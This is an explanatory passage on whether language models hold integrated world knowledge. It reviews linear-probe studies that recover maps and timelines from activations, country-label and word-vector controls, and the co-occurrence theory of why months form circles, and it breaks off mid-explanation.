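# Structured world representations as evidence of integrated knowledge in language models

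## Integrated and fragmented knowledge, and how a model's activations are read

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. During training it learns many facts, such as where cities are, when people died and which company owns which brand. Researchers study how a model stores these facts by examining the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Some studies have found order in these numbers. For example, one simple formula can recover the latitude and longitude of thousands of places from the numbers a model computes for their names. Other studies have found models that store two facts but fail to combine them.

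Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, contrasted two hypotheses. One is that a language model learns a massive collection of correlations but no coherent model of whatever produced its training text. The other is that compressing the text leads it to learn a compact, coherent model of the world the text describes. They took their results to favour the second. Whether such results do favour it depends on what makes knowledge integrated, a question philosophers had studied in human believers long before anyone could ask it about neural networks.

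### Lewis's street and railway

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own beliefs. He once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. The three beliefs cannot all be true, because a street and a railway that fit the first two must differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

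Lewis denied that he had ever believed the contradiction. He wrote that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and that he drew on different fragments in different situations. One fragment included the street's direction, another included the railway's, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent on its own. As soon as the fragments were joined, he came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

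Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes the case in terms of behaviour. This Lewis points across the street when asked on Nassau Street which way is north, but along the track when asked on the train. Wherever he is, he would walk at right angles to the street or the track to reach the other. No single map of Princeton explains all three habits. Egan calls a model of someone's beliefs unified if the same information guides everything the person does, and fragmented if different information can guide different behaviour.

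A person's knowledge can be fragmented without containing a contradiction. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but he cannot say who lives in 23-H when asked that directly. Nothing in his memory is false, and the same fact answers both questions. A phone book has the same limitation, since it is easy to find a number from a name but impractical to find a name from a number. Elga and Rayo propose to describe such a person with an "access table", in which each row pairs a circumstance with the information available in it. They meant these tables to be neutral about the underlying mechanism, so that creatures with very different minds could have a row in common.

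Here, knowledge is *integrated* when stored information is organized together and its holder can combine it across questions, inferences and updates. It is *fragmented* when the information is available for some questions but not for others that call for the same facts. Both come in degrees, and neither is the same as accuracy, since a person can hold a thoroughly integrated picture that is wrong. Fragmented knowledge can still be orderly. Lewis on the train had a serviceable map in his head and used it to find his way. Someone who could inspect only that fragment would have found it orderly and seen no sign of a problem.

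### How a language model recalls a fact

A model first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. The list for one token at one layer is that token's *activation*. A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It adds to it, and in most models the addition has two parts:

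new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The running total is called the *residual stream*. Attention moves information between tokens through units called attention heads. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately.

In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) walks through an idealized example, the text "Michael Jordan plays". He compares the properties that an activation can encode to sliders, which the layers push up or down. An attention head carries the information "Michael" to the token "Jordan". An MLP combines the two names into a single feature that stands for Michael Jordan, which triggers associations stored in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. These associations raise the sliders for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" at the token "Jordan". Another attention head copies the relevant information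 to the last token, where the model predicts "basketball". In the simplest case, the fact that Jordan plays basketball is stored as one weight linking two features.

Most of the experiments behind this picture come from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and used only prompts that the model completed correctly (here with "Apple"). The models recalled facts in three steps.

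1. *Enrichment.* Over the early and middle layers, the activation of the subject's last token fills up with related information. When the researchers translated GPT-2's activation for "Iron Man" at layer 40 into vocabulary, the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers close to half of the fifty top words for a subject were plausible attributes of it. Cancelling the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, and cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.
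2. *Passing on the relation.* The words that specify the question ("is owned by") send their information to the last token. Blocking this route lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%.
3. *Extraction.* In somewhat higher layers the last token attends to the subject and draws out the one attribute that the question asks for. Blocking that route lowered the probability by up to 60%. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of attention at some layer already had the final answer as its top word. In the subject's own activation that answer had ranked, on average, around thousandth.

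The roles of early MLPs and attention layers in recalling facts vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early MLPs were dominant in GPT and LLaMA models, which matches the older account. In models based on Qwen, the early attention layers contributed more.

This account of recall doesn't show whether a model's knowledge is integrated, because a model made up entirely of separate associations could answer "Apple" by the same steps. But enrichment gathers much of what a model has stored about each subject into one activation, so researchers can test whether the activations of many subjects are organized in the same way. Any such organization is only indirect evidence of how the knowledge is stored, because the facts are stored permanently in the weights and an activation holds only what the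 model has retrieved in response to the current text.

### What a linear probe is

A *linear probe* is a linear formula that researchers fit to predict some property from a model's activations. Imagine a model whose activations consist of a single number. For the token "Cairo" the number is 1.0, for "Rome" 2.2 and for "Oslo" 4.0. The cities' latitudes are about 30, 42 and 60 degrees north, and the formula

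latitude = 20 + 10 × activation

fits all three. Three points are easy to fit, so the test is a city that played no part in the fitting. If the activation for "Paris" is 2.9, the formula gives 49 degrees, which is right. The latitude of Paris was there to read.

Real activations are longer, with between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers in the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark examined. The probe has a weight for each number. The researchers choose weights that make the squared errors small, with a penalty on large weights to discourage accidental fits. They then score the probe on entities they didn't use to choose the weights.

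A probe with thousands of adjustable weights may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews how this can happen. For example, the probe may memorize its labels, which researchers can check by fitting the same kind of probe to randomized labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its score on the real labels means little. Researchers prefer linear probes partly because they tend to pass this check, while more flexible probes tend to fail it.

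Gurnee and Tegmark raise a subtler worry about their own maps. Suppose a model stores only which country a place is in, with an on-off switch for each country. A probe could still produce latitudes by giving the switches weights of, say, 30 for Egypt, 42 for Italy and 60 for Norway. Every place would land near the middle of its country and the result would look like a map, but the model would have supplied only the country labels, and the geometry would have come from the researchers' list of latitudes. A *held-out block test* guards against this by fitting the probe without any places in Norway and then testing it on Norway. If the model stored only country labels, the probe would have no fitted weight for Norway and so no basis for predicting its latitude.

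A probe that passes all these tests still doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose the toy model also stores a second number for each token, and its later layers read only that one. The first number still predicts latitude just as well, but changing it has no effect on the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make this point generally in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They add that it is a practical danger, because when activation vectors have enough entries, some linear formula will probably pick out a simple aspect of the world that the rest of the network ignores.

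In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can read from its activations. They trained tiny two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the nesting depth off the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Erasing the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points on widely separated pairs, compared with about 1 point for a random link. The model can therefore do without the erased directions, although further interventions found that they play some part in steering attention.

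The gap between what a probe can read and what influences the output also appears in models of ordinary size. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and breaks it down into the features it draws on. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The size of the gap varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looks at how models encode the broader category a thing belongs to. Two Llama models did relatively well on both readability and influence over the output, while in Qwen3 14B the category was often readable but had weak influence.

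The remedy in all these studies is *intervention*: change the activation by hand and see whether the output changes as predicted.

### The argument for integration, and the opposing view

The case for integrated knowledge in language models is seldom set out in full. Written as an argument, it needs five premises.

1. One readout, such as a single linear probe, recovers facts about many entities.
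2. The organization it reveals lies in the model, and the probe does not supply it.
3. That organization mirrors relations in the world, such as which cities are near each other.
4. The model uses it to produce its output.
5. The model combines what it stores when it answers questions, draws inferences and takes in new information.

Therefore, the model's knowledge is integrated.

Probing bears on the first three premises and intervention on the fourth. Testing the fifth requires watching what a model does with several facts at once. Most of the excitement about maps inside language models rests on premises 1 to 3, which are far from enough to establish the conclusion. Lewis's example illustrates the gap. His fragment on the train was an organized piece of geography, most of it presumably right, and he acted on it. Something close to premises 1 to 4 held of that fragment, but premise 5 failed.

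Although the argument depends heavily on the fifth premise, it also needs the first four, because integration, as defined above, has two parts. A system could give the right combined answers because someone had stored each one separately, in which case its information would not be organized together. Premises 1 to 4 specify how the information is organized and connect that organization to the output.

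The conclusion can also hold for some subjects but not others. Li and colleagues define a "local" world model as one that operates only for some range of inputs, and they speculate that a local model is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

On the opposing view, a language model holds a very large number of local associations, each triggered by the right cue, with little or nothing connecting them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), which rejects this view, describes its most extreme form, in which the model only matches statistical patterns of words, as if it had tallied how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a". A weaker version allows associations as abstract as Beckmann's link between Jordan and basketball, so long as each operates independently. This version fits the mechanics of recall well.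 Geva and colleagues found single attention heads in GPT-2 whose weights encode hundreds of subject-attribute pairings, which is about what one would expect of a store of separate facts. The weaker version can also explain the probe results. Texts mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts, so the cities' activations are similar, and a map appears even though the model has no use for one.

Good answers alone cannot show that a model's knowledge is integrated, because very different internal structures can produce the same output. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) recreate a demonstration with two small networks that draw nearly identical pictures of a butterfly, pixel by pixel. One evolved on a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and its internal units follow the butterfly's symmetry. The other learned to copy the finished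 image by gradient descent, the standard training method, and its internal patterns are irregular and ignore the symmetry. These are toy image networks, and how far the result applies to language models is an open question.

Both views could apply to the same model. Beckmann and Queloz think that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with shallow shortcuts, and that one should ask which of them handles a given task. A model could use something like a map to answer a question about distance, but a stored phrase to name a capital. It would then be in roughly Lewis's position, with a good map that it uses only some of the time.

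## Reading places and dates off activations

Most work on maps inside language models goes back to a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark. They examined the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and six smaller Pythia models. Both model families are now old, but the study still matters because it covered tens of thousands of places and people, and because Gurnee and Tegmark looked for ways their own maps could mislead.

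### Six datasets and one formula

They compiled six lists of names, three for space and three for time. The world list contains cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, because a model had probably never learned about them. The list of historical figures contains people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, limited to the 350 most famous from each decade. Another list contains *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

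The procedure was the same for every list. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the last token of the name, layer by layer. For any one layer this gives a table of numbers A, with a row for each entity and a column for each entry of the activation. A second table, Y, holds the true coordinates or dates. The probe's weights W are the ones that make

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

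as small as possible. The first term is the total squared error, and the second is the penalty on large weights. This method is *ridge regression*, and it has an exact solution,

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. The number λ sets how heavily large weights count. Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by leaving out training items one at a time and checking how well the rest predicted them. When they set names aside for testing, they kept all the works of one artist on the same side of the split, and likewise all the buildings of one New York complex, so that a probe could not profit from near-duplicates.

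The main score is R², which compares the probe with someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than that has a negative score.

| Dataset | Entities | What the probe predicts | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
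| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

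When plotted, the 70B model's predictions for the world form a recognizable map, with the continents in the right places. Predictions were least accurate for New York, as Gurnee and Tegmark had expected, since few texts mention places such as the Borden Avenue Bridge. The largest model also had its biggest relative lead over the smaller ones there.

Scores rose smoothly over the first half of a model's layers and then levelled off. This fits the enrichment step of factual recall, in which the model adds what it has stored about a subject to that subject's activation. Larger models scored higher throughout. The Pythia models scored well below Llama-2, probably because they were trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion.

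Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 units. It never improved R² by more than 0.02 and did worse on several datasets, so the information seems to be available in linear form. This may not hold for every model. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) studies models trained on descriptions of the relative positions of nearby places. In those models, nonlinear probes predicted positions more accurately than linear ones.

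Asking Llama-2 for the latitude and longitude of a place before giving its name made almost no difference to the scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them surprisingly much, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat. For headlines, reading the activation at a full stop added after the last word helped, perhaps because models use full stops to collect information about the sentence.

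### Country labels or coordinates

Country labels might account for the world map. Gurnee and Tegmark expected Llama-2 to have something like an on-off switch for each country, and a probe could produce a map from these switches by placing every city at its country's centre.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) calculates how well such a probe could do. It uses a predictor that is given each place's country and always answers with that country's average position, so Marseille gets the average position for France. On the same world places, this predictor reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.911 from the probe on the 70B model. A high R² for the world map is therefore no evidence against the country-label explanation.

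The held-out block test is more informative. Gurnee and Tegmark ran it for each country in turn, and did the same with US states, New York boroughs, and centuries, decades or years. To score the results they used the proximity error, because an error of 500 km matters far more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. To compute it for Oslo, one counts the places that the probe puts closer to the real Oslo than it puts Oslo itself, and divides by the number of places. Random predictions give 0.5. These are the averages for the 70B model:

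| Dataset | Blocks held out | Error with the usual split | Error with the block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | countries | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | states | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | boroughs | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | centuries | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decades | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | years | 0.182 | 0.200 |

When whole countries were held out of the probe's training data, its error on them was 0.164. This is more than twice the usual error but far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the activations contain more than country labels. In New York, the probe predicted locations poorly when a borough was held out. On the timelines, holding out data barely raised the error.

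Plots of the held-out countries show that the probe generally put a country in the right direction from the middle of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to the model having its own coordinate system, which the probe must convert into degrees. If that system squeezes Europe together and stretches Africa out, for example, the probe can correct for these distortions only where it has training examples, so it gets the distance wrong for countries without any.

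Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence and conceded that another explanation remained open. A model might store a hierarchy of labels, some of which cut across borders. If it has a label for "Nordic" as well as one for each country, a probe fitted without Norway still learns from Sweden and Finland that "Nordic" goes with high latitudes, and it will put Norwegian towns somewhere around Stockholm. That is the right direction but the wrong position, as in the plots. The proximity error would also be low, because the probe would put few other places closer to Oslo's true location. The two explanations also overlap. Gurnee and Tegmark guessed that models locate a place by combining its nearest reference points at several scales, like a mesh that gets finer as models grow. A hierarchy of regions with enough overlapping labels would be such a mesh.

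A similar worry concerns kinds of places. The model might represent the latitude of cities and the latitude of lakes along unrelated directions in its activations, with the probe adding the two together. To check, they left one kind of entity out when fitting a probe, then tested the probe on that kind. The error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and did not rise for historical figures. It rose more for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. Even there the probe mostly kept the items in the right order, so it seems to have shifted a whole category by some years, as might happen if the books in the list tend to be older than the songs.

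The probes still have many weights, up to 8,192 for each coordinate. Gurnee and Tegmark reduced this number by first compressing the activations to their *principal components*, the few directions along which the entities differ most. Probes with a hundredth or a thousandth of the original weights got the order of places and dates roughly right, but R² needed many more components to recover. Position in space or time therefore accounts for much of the difference between the activations for different names. The additional weights seem to mostly convert the model's scale into degrees and years.

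A much simpler method gives a similar result. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, studied commercial text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for use in search. They took two pairs of places from opposite ends of the scale, subtracted the embeddings at one end from those at the other to get a direction, and measured how far every other place lay along it. With a Google model, the scores correlated at 0.80 with true latitude and at 0.94 with true longitude. Four labelled places contain too little information to produce the layout of the world, so the order must come from the embeddings. The method also made some odd errors, such as placing the Statue of Liberty far from New York, possibly because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

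### How much simple word vectors already contain

Even if the layout comes from the model, a much simpler system may be able to produce one. Long before Llama-2, researchers represented each word by a list of numbers computed from co-occurrence statistics. These *static word vectors* involve no layers or attention, and a word has the same vector in every sentence.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared language models with static word vectors. They probed GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, two other early language models, for the locations of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. Average errors ran from 2,500 to 5,000 km, accurate enough to identify the continent but little more. A linear probe on the larger BERT model had 56% less error than one fitted to shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 50% for static vectors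 from Word2Vec and only 36% for GPT-2. With a more flexible probe, Word2Vec outperformed every language model. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models had learned "limited" geographic knowledge, but noted that the larger models did better.

Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the poor result to the models' small size. The largest had 345 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as Llama-2-70B. The jump from "limited" to 0.911 supports their explanation. But they did not test static vectors on their own lists, so it remained unclear how much of the new score a simple method could have matched.

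Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and got an R² between 0.50 and 0.59 for the coordinates of the world places, and between 0.42 and 0.57 for the historical figures' years of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78 in the same set-up. Part of the difference arises because "Georgia" or "Henry" has the same static vector whichever place or person it refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors that each belong to a single Wikipedia article and reflect the words around links to it. These reached 0.79 on both coordinates, about level with Pythia-2.8B, and matched Llama-2-7B on year of death.

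The comparison favours the simple method, because the article vectors are given the identity of each place or person, whereas a language model has to work it out from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of much of the test data. Even so, Llama-2-7B was far more precise. Half of its predictions fell within about 760 km of the true location, against about 2,450 km for the article vectors. Still, the simple method recovers much of the map, though nobody would describe it as having a model of the world. It can do this because the text itself has regularities, which *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically.

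According to Barenholtz, the language model mostly adds better sorting of places into countries. To measure how well predictions arranged places within each country, Barenholtz subtracted the country's average from both the true and the predicted positions and correlated what was left. A map made of country labels alone would score 0. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while GloVe word vectors scored 0.06 and 0.05. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's country raised the overall R² from 0.88 to 0.93 or 0.94.

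A further experiment is less favourable to the country-label explanation. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a place's country could linearly predict, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its R² was practically zero because the remainder held no linear information about country. Yet the new probe ordered places within their countries better than the old one had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama-2-7B. The original probe had presumably been fitted mainly to differences between countries, because getting those right reduces squared error far more. When Barenholtz also removed what the activations shared with GloVe vectors, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39.

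This seems to mean that the strict country-label explanation is false, at least for Llama-2-7B. The activations contain some local geography, most of which is not in the word vectors. That geography could still consist of finer labels, such as the province a place is in. The names themselves may also help, since about a quarter of the entries in the world list originally included a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark kept at the front of the name, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

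### Flat map, globe or loop

Longitude, unlike latitude, wraps around the Earth and meets itself in the Pacific. An ordinary longitude probe uses a scale from −180 to 180 degrees, which puts Fiji and Samoa at opposite ends even though they are neighbours. To find out whether a model's own layout wraps around, researchers have to compare the shape of that layout with the Earth's.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, did this with three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each text stated where three people live and asked which of two lives closer to the third. The researchers compared four ways of measuring the distances between cities: on a flat map, on a cylinder, straight through the Earth, and along the Earth's surface. For each one, they looked for a linear projection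 of the activations that reproduced the distances, and measured the misfit on held-out texts.

The globe fitted best in all three models, scoring 2.14 to 2.29, compared with 1.98 to 2.12 for surface distances (higher is better). These margins are small, and Tiblias and colleagues warn that rival shapes often have similar scores. The models also did poorly on the task itself. They picked the right person out of two in 49 to 55% of cases, so any globe-like representation they had did not help them much.

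Feuerstein and colleagues split the world into three arcs, from Manhattan to Budapest, from Budapest to Tokyo, and from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. If the embeddings represented longitude as a line with a break in the Pacific, places on the third arc should have been out of order. Instead, that arc had the most accurate order, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means perfect order) of 0.85, compared with 0.79 and 0.45 for the other two. They say only that the model may be capturing a circular longitude. This caution is right because they used a separate axis for each arc, and three well-ordered arcs don't necessarily form a circle. Based on the two studies, longitude probably does wrap around in at least some models, but the evidence from both is far from conclusive.

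The shape affects how to interpret the hardest test in Barenholtz's study, which held out whole continents. Every representation failed it. Llama-2-7B scored an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. The positions of neighbours on several sides help the probe place a held-out country, but a held-out continent has few neighbours, so the probe has to extrapolate.

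The longitude failure proves little, because even a model with a perfect internal globe would fail this test. No linear formula converts positions on a globe into degrees of longitude, and one fitted to the rest of the world gives large errors in the Americas. The latitude failure is harder to explain. Latitude on a globe depends only on the distance north or south of the equatorial plane, so a linear probe could learn the relationship on some continents and apply it to others. Instead, the typical latitude error for Europe was 34 degrees, roughly the distance from Oslo to the Sahara. Either Llama-2-7B has no single north-south direction that holds worldwide, or a probe fitted to four continents does not find it. Barenholtz did not test the 13B and 70B models, which may do better.

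### Timelines

The results for dates are similar, but R² is harder to interpret because the historical figures span nearly 3,000 years and almost all of the variation in their years of death lies between centuries. A predictor given only the right century scores an R² that rounds to 1.00. Llama-2-7B's 0.78 therefore mainly reflects how often it gets the era right. In Barenholtz's tests, its typical error was 95 years, and the correlation between its predictions and the true dates within a century was only 0.12.

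Models can date recent works more precisely than by century. The songs, films and books in Gurnee and Tegmark's list all appeared between 1950 and 2020, and the 70B model's probe reached 0.885. A probe that sorted them only by century would have scored much lower. Barenholtz did not rerun this list or the headlines. Perhaps models date recent works more precisely because texts about them often include the date, while few texts discuss whether a medieval bishop died in 1210 or 1260.

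Placing a year in time is easier for a model than dating Dante's death, because the year's name already gives its position. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) examines years with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large stock. Once the features for years were separated from the rest, the years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.97. For lengths of time, from a day to four years, Tiblias and colleagues found that a logarithmic scale fitted best, so that a day and a week are about as far apart as a month and half a year. They note that the durations in their texts were spaced roughly logarithmically, which may have produced the effect.

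The available evidence suggests that such timelines mostly don't extend beyond the period researchers use to find them. Feuerstein and colleagues first ordered US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, using three pairs of early and late speeches to define the axis. The rank correlation with the true dates was 0.79 for one embedding model and 0.59 for another. They then ordered days of world news from May 2020 to October 2025, using one averaged embedding per day. The axis ordered days between the early and late examples well, but not days before or after them. An axis drawn from nearby dates worked better than one drawn from the whole period.

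Feuerstein and colleagues infer that the axis follows the changing content of the news rather than time in general. That is plausible, since an axis that runs from lockdowns to later events need not continue in a straight line into the following year. Some order remained when they masked years, events and people's names, but they describe these controls as preliminary. Barenholtz's results for held-out periods are a little more encouraging. With one long stretch of history left out at a time, static word vectors did worse than guessing the average, while Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.19. Leaving out a century had barely affected Gurnee and Tegmark's timelines, but their probe was trained on data from the centuries before and after.

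### Finer geography in newer models

Sparse autoencoders, unlike probes, do not need labels, so they can show whether geographic features emerge without anyone specifying them in advance. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, applied one to place names, using data derived from Mistral-7B-Instruct. They tested the features for *spatial autocorrelation*, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values, and found features with clear spatial patterns tied to the places' locations. A feature active only for one region would pass this test, so the result is consistent with either regional labels or coordinates.

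De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues later described probes and sparse autoencoders as providing only preliminary evidence, and turned to a form of intervention, in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026). They gave Gemma 2 2B sentences that place a British town a stated distance from a city, such as "two hundred miles from the city of". They then replaced part of the model's computation with what it had computed for a version of the sentence that used "near" instead. Across 249 towns, the replacement shifted the model's predictions most when it overwrote the number in the early layers, and more for hundreds of miles than for short distances. The effect was weaker and more spread out at the words "miles from". These results concern how the model handles a stated distance, and do not yet show that it uses an internal map.

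In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) compared what probes can read with what models answer. They asked seven models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families about small districts in English cities, including their direction, their distance ("close" meant within about 48 km) and whether one area borders or lies within another. Linear classifiers could read these relations off the activations of most models and generalized fairly well to a region not used to fit them. The Mistral models were consistently worse.

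The answers were less orderly. The models did moderately well on multiple-choice questions but scored low when Radouane and colleagues paired each yes-or-no question with its opposite, such as whether Prescot is west or east of Todmorden, and gave credit only if a model answered both correctly. Adding the measured distance and the threshold for "close" to the question did not improve these scores.

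## How maps and timelines arise from word statistics

Karkada and colleagues explain why even static word vectors yield a rough map of the world. Two months, two years or two places appear near each other in text at a rate that depends mainly on the distance between them in time or space. This gives a table of such rates a regular structure, so compressing it produces vectors that lie on a circle for months, a curve for years and a sheet for places.

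### From counts to vectors

The theory starts from two kinds of probability. Pᵢ is the share of word i in a text, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of the pair i and j among all pairs of nearby words. Karkada and colleagues counted words as nearby if they stood at most 16 words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight. If two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The *normalized co-occurrence matrix* M is a table with a row and a column for each word, and it records how far each pair departs from this chance level:

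Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The values run from −2 to 2, and 0 means that two words appear together as often as chance predicts. Two words that appear together twice as often as chance predicts have a value of 1/1.5, or 0.67. The formula closely approximates an older measure, *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which is log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ) and comes to 0.69 for the same pair.

Training Word2Vec or a similar method approximately chooses word vectors whose inner products match the table M as closely as possible. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Because the vectors have far fewer entries than the vocabulary has words, they cannot match M exactly, and the closest match keeps the strongest patterns in M.

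These patterns are the *eigenvectors* of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, for which multiplication by M scales every number by the same factor, called the *eigenvalue*. A word's vector consists of that word's entries in the leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

### An example with four seasons

Suppose a language had only four words, with these invented values of M:

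| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

A season gets 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with its opposite. The table has four eigenvectors:

| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
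| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

We can check the second pattern by multiplying it by each row. The winter row gives 1×1 + 0.5×0 + 0.2×(−1) + 0.5×0 = 0.8, the spring row gives 0, the summer row −0.8 and the autumn row 0, so the result is 0.8 times the original pattern.

Centring the vectors (subtracting their average) removes the first pattern, because it is the same for every season. The next two patterns are equally strong. Scaling each to length 1 and multiplying by √0.8 puts winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). These points are the corners of a square, in calendar order. The order comes from the values in the table, so listing the seasons alphabetically would give the same square.

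The last pattern lifts winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the square into a saddle. The twelve months also form a saddle in three dimensions, which researchers call a Pringle, after the crisp.

### Why the patterns are waves

The square is a coarse circle, and the same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced items on a loop. Number the months m = 0 to 11, and suppose that M depends only on the gap d between two months, with the same value C(d) in both directions. Now try the pattern cos(θm), where θ is a multiple of 30 degrees so that the wave closes up after a year. Multiplying it by the table gives, for month m, the sum over all gaps of C(d) cos(θ(m + d)). By the addition formula,

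cos(θ(m + d)) = cos(θm) cos(θd) − sin(θm) sin(θd).

The sine terms for d and −d cancel, which leaves

[sum over d of C(d) cos(θd)] × cos(θm).

The bracket does not depend on the month, so the wave is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The same steps show that sin(θm) is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. Waves therefore come in equally strong pairs, a sine and a cosine of the same wavelength, and plotting one against the other traces out a circle.

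Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues. M is highest for months close together, and a slow wave is nearly the same in neighbouring months, so their contributions add up, while in a fast wave they cancel. Karkada and colleagues found that M falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between months. For an exponential falloff, the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency k is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²), where σ measures how far the association reaches. Two dimensions are enough to show the circle because the eigenvalues shrink as frequency increases.

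A timeline has two ends, so whole waves no longer fit exactly and the years lie along an open curve. On a map, the waves run in two dimensions, and the slowest ones change gradually from one side of the region to the other.

### From waves to a coordinate

If a vector's entries are waves, a linear probe with the right weights turns them into a position, because a sum of waves can reproduce any position. On a timeline scaled to run from −1 to 1,

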